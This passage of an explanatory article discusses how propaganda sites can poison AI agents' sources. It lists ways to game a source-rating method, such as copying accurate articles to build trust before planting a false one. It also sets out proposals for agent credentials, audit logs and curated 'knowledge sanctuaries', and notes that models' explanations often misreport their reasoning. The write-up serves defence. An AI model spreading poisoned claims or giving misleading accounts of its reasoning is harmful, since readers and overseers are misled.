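The method has other weaknesses that this test did not cover. Weights depend on the calendar year, so a site that published accurate articles in January and false ones in November would get no extra penalty for the false ones being more recent. Someone could copy twenty accurate articles to earn a good rating before planting a false one. In a data void, a Google search for evidence might return only other copies of the claim, so the claim could pass the fact check.

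### Google DeepMind's proposals

Marchal and colleagues also consider a web that is largely both read and written by agents. An agent may rely on another agent's report, which in turn relied on a third agent's, so knowing the final publisher would reveal little about where a claim began. This already happens on a small scale. Sadeghi notes that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots' answers to support their claims, which makes the chatbot look like an independent source.

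One technical proposal is to give each agent a signed credential stating who owns it, which model it runs on and what it may do. Agents would log the questions they asked one another, the sources they used and how they weighed them. If two agents disagreed, a third could inspect the logs. The logs could also show that ten reports all came from one Pravda article, which the reports' ages and publishers would not reveal. This would work only if the agents kept honest logs, and people running a propaganda network would have no reason to make their agents do so.

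They would also require an agent to explain how it reached a conclusion and what evidence would change it. A reader could then see that a claim rested on one unfamiliar site. But they acknowledge that a model's explanation often does not reflect how it reached its answer, so a record kept by the search software would be more dependable.

Another proposal is for libraries, universities and cultural organisations to maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-checked scientific, historical and cultural material. Curators could accept a sound article published yesterday and reject a fifty-year-old hoax, which no age filter can do. The collections would help most with established knowledge and least with a story like the Danish pilot's, which nobody would have had time to check. Curators would also decide whose work to include, and Marchal and colleagues want communities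 to have a say in how AI systems represent their knowledge. They have not tested any of these proposals.
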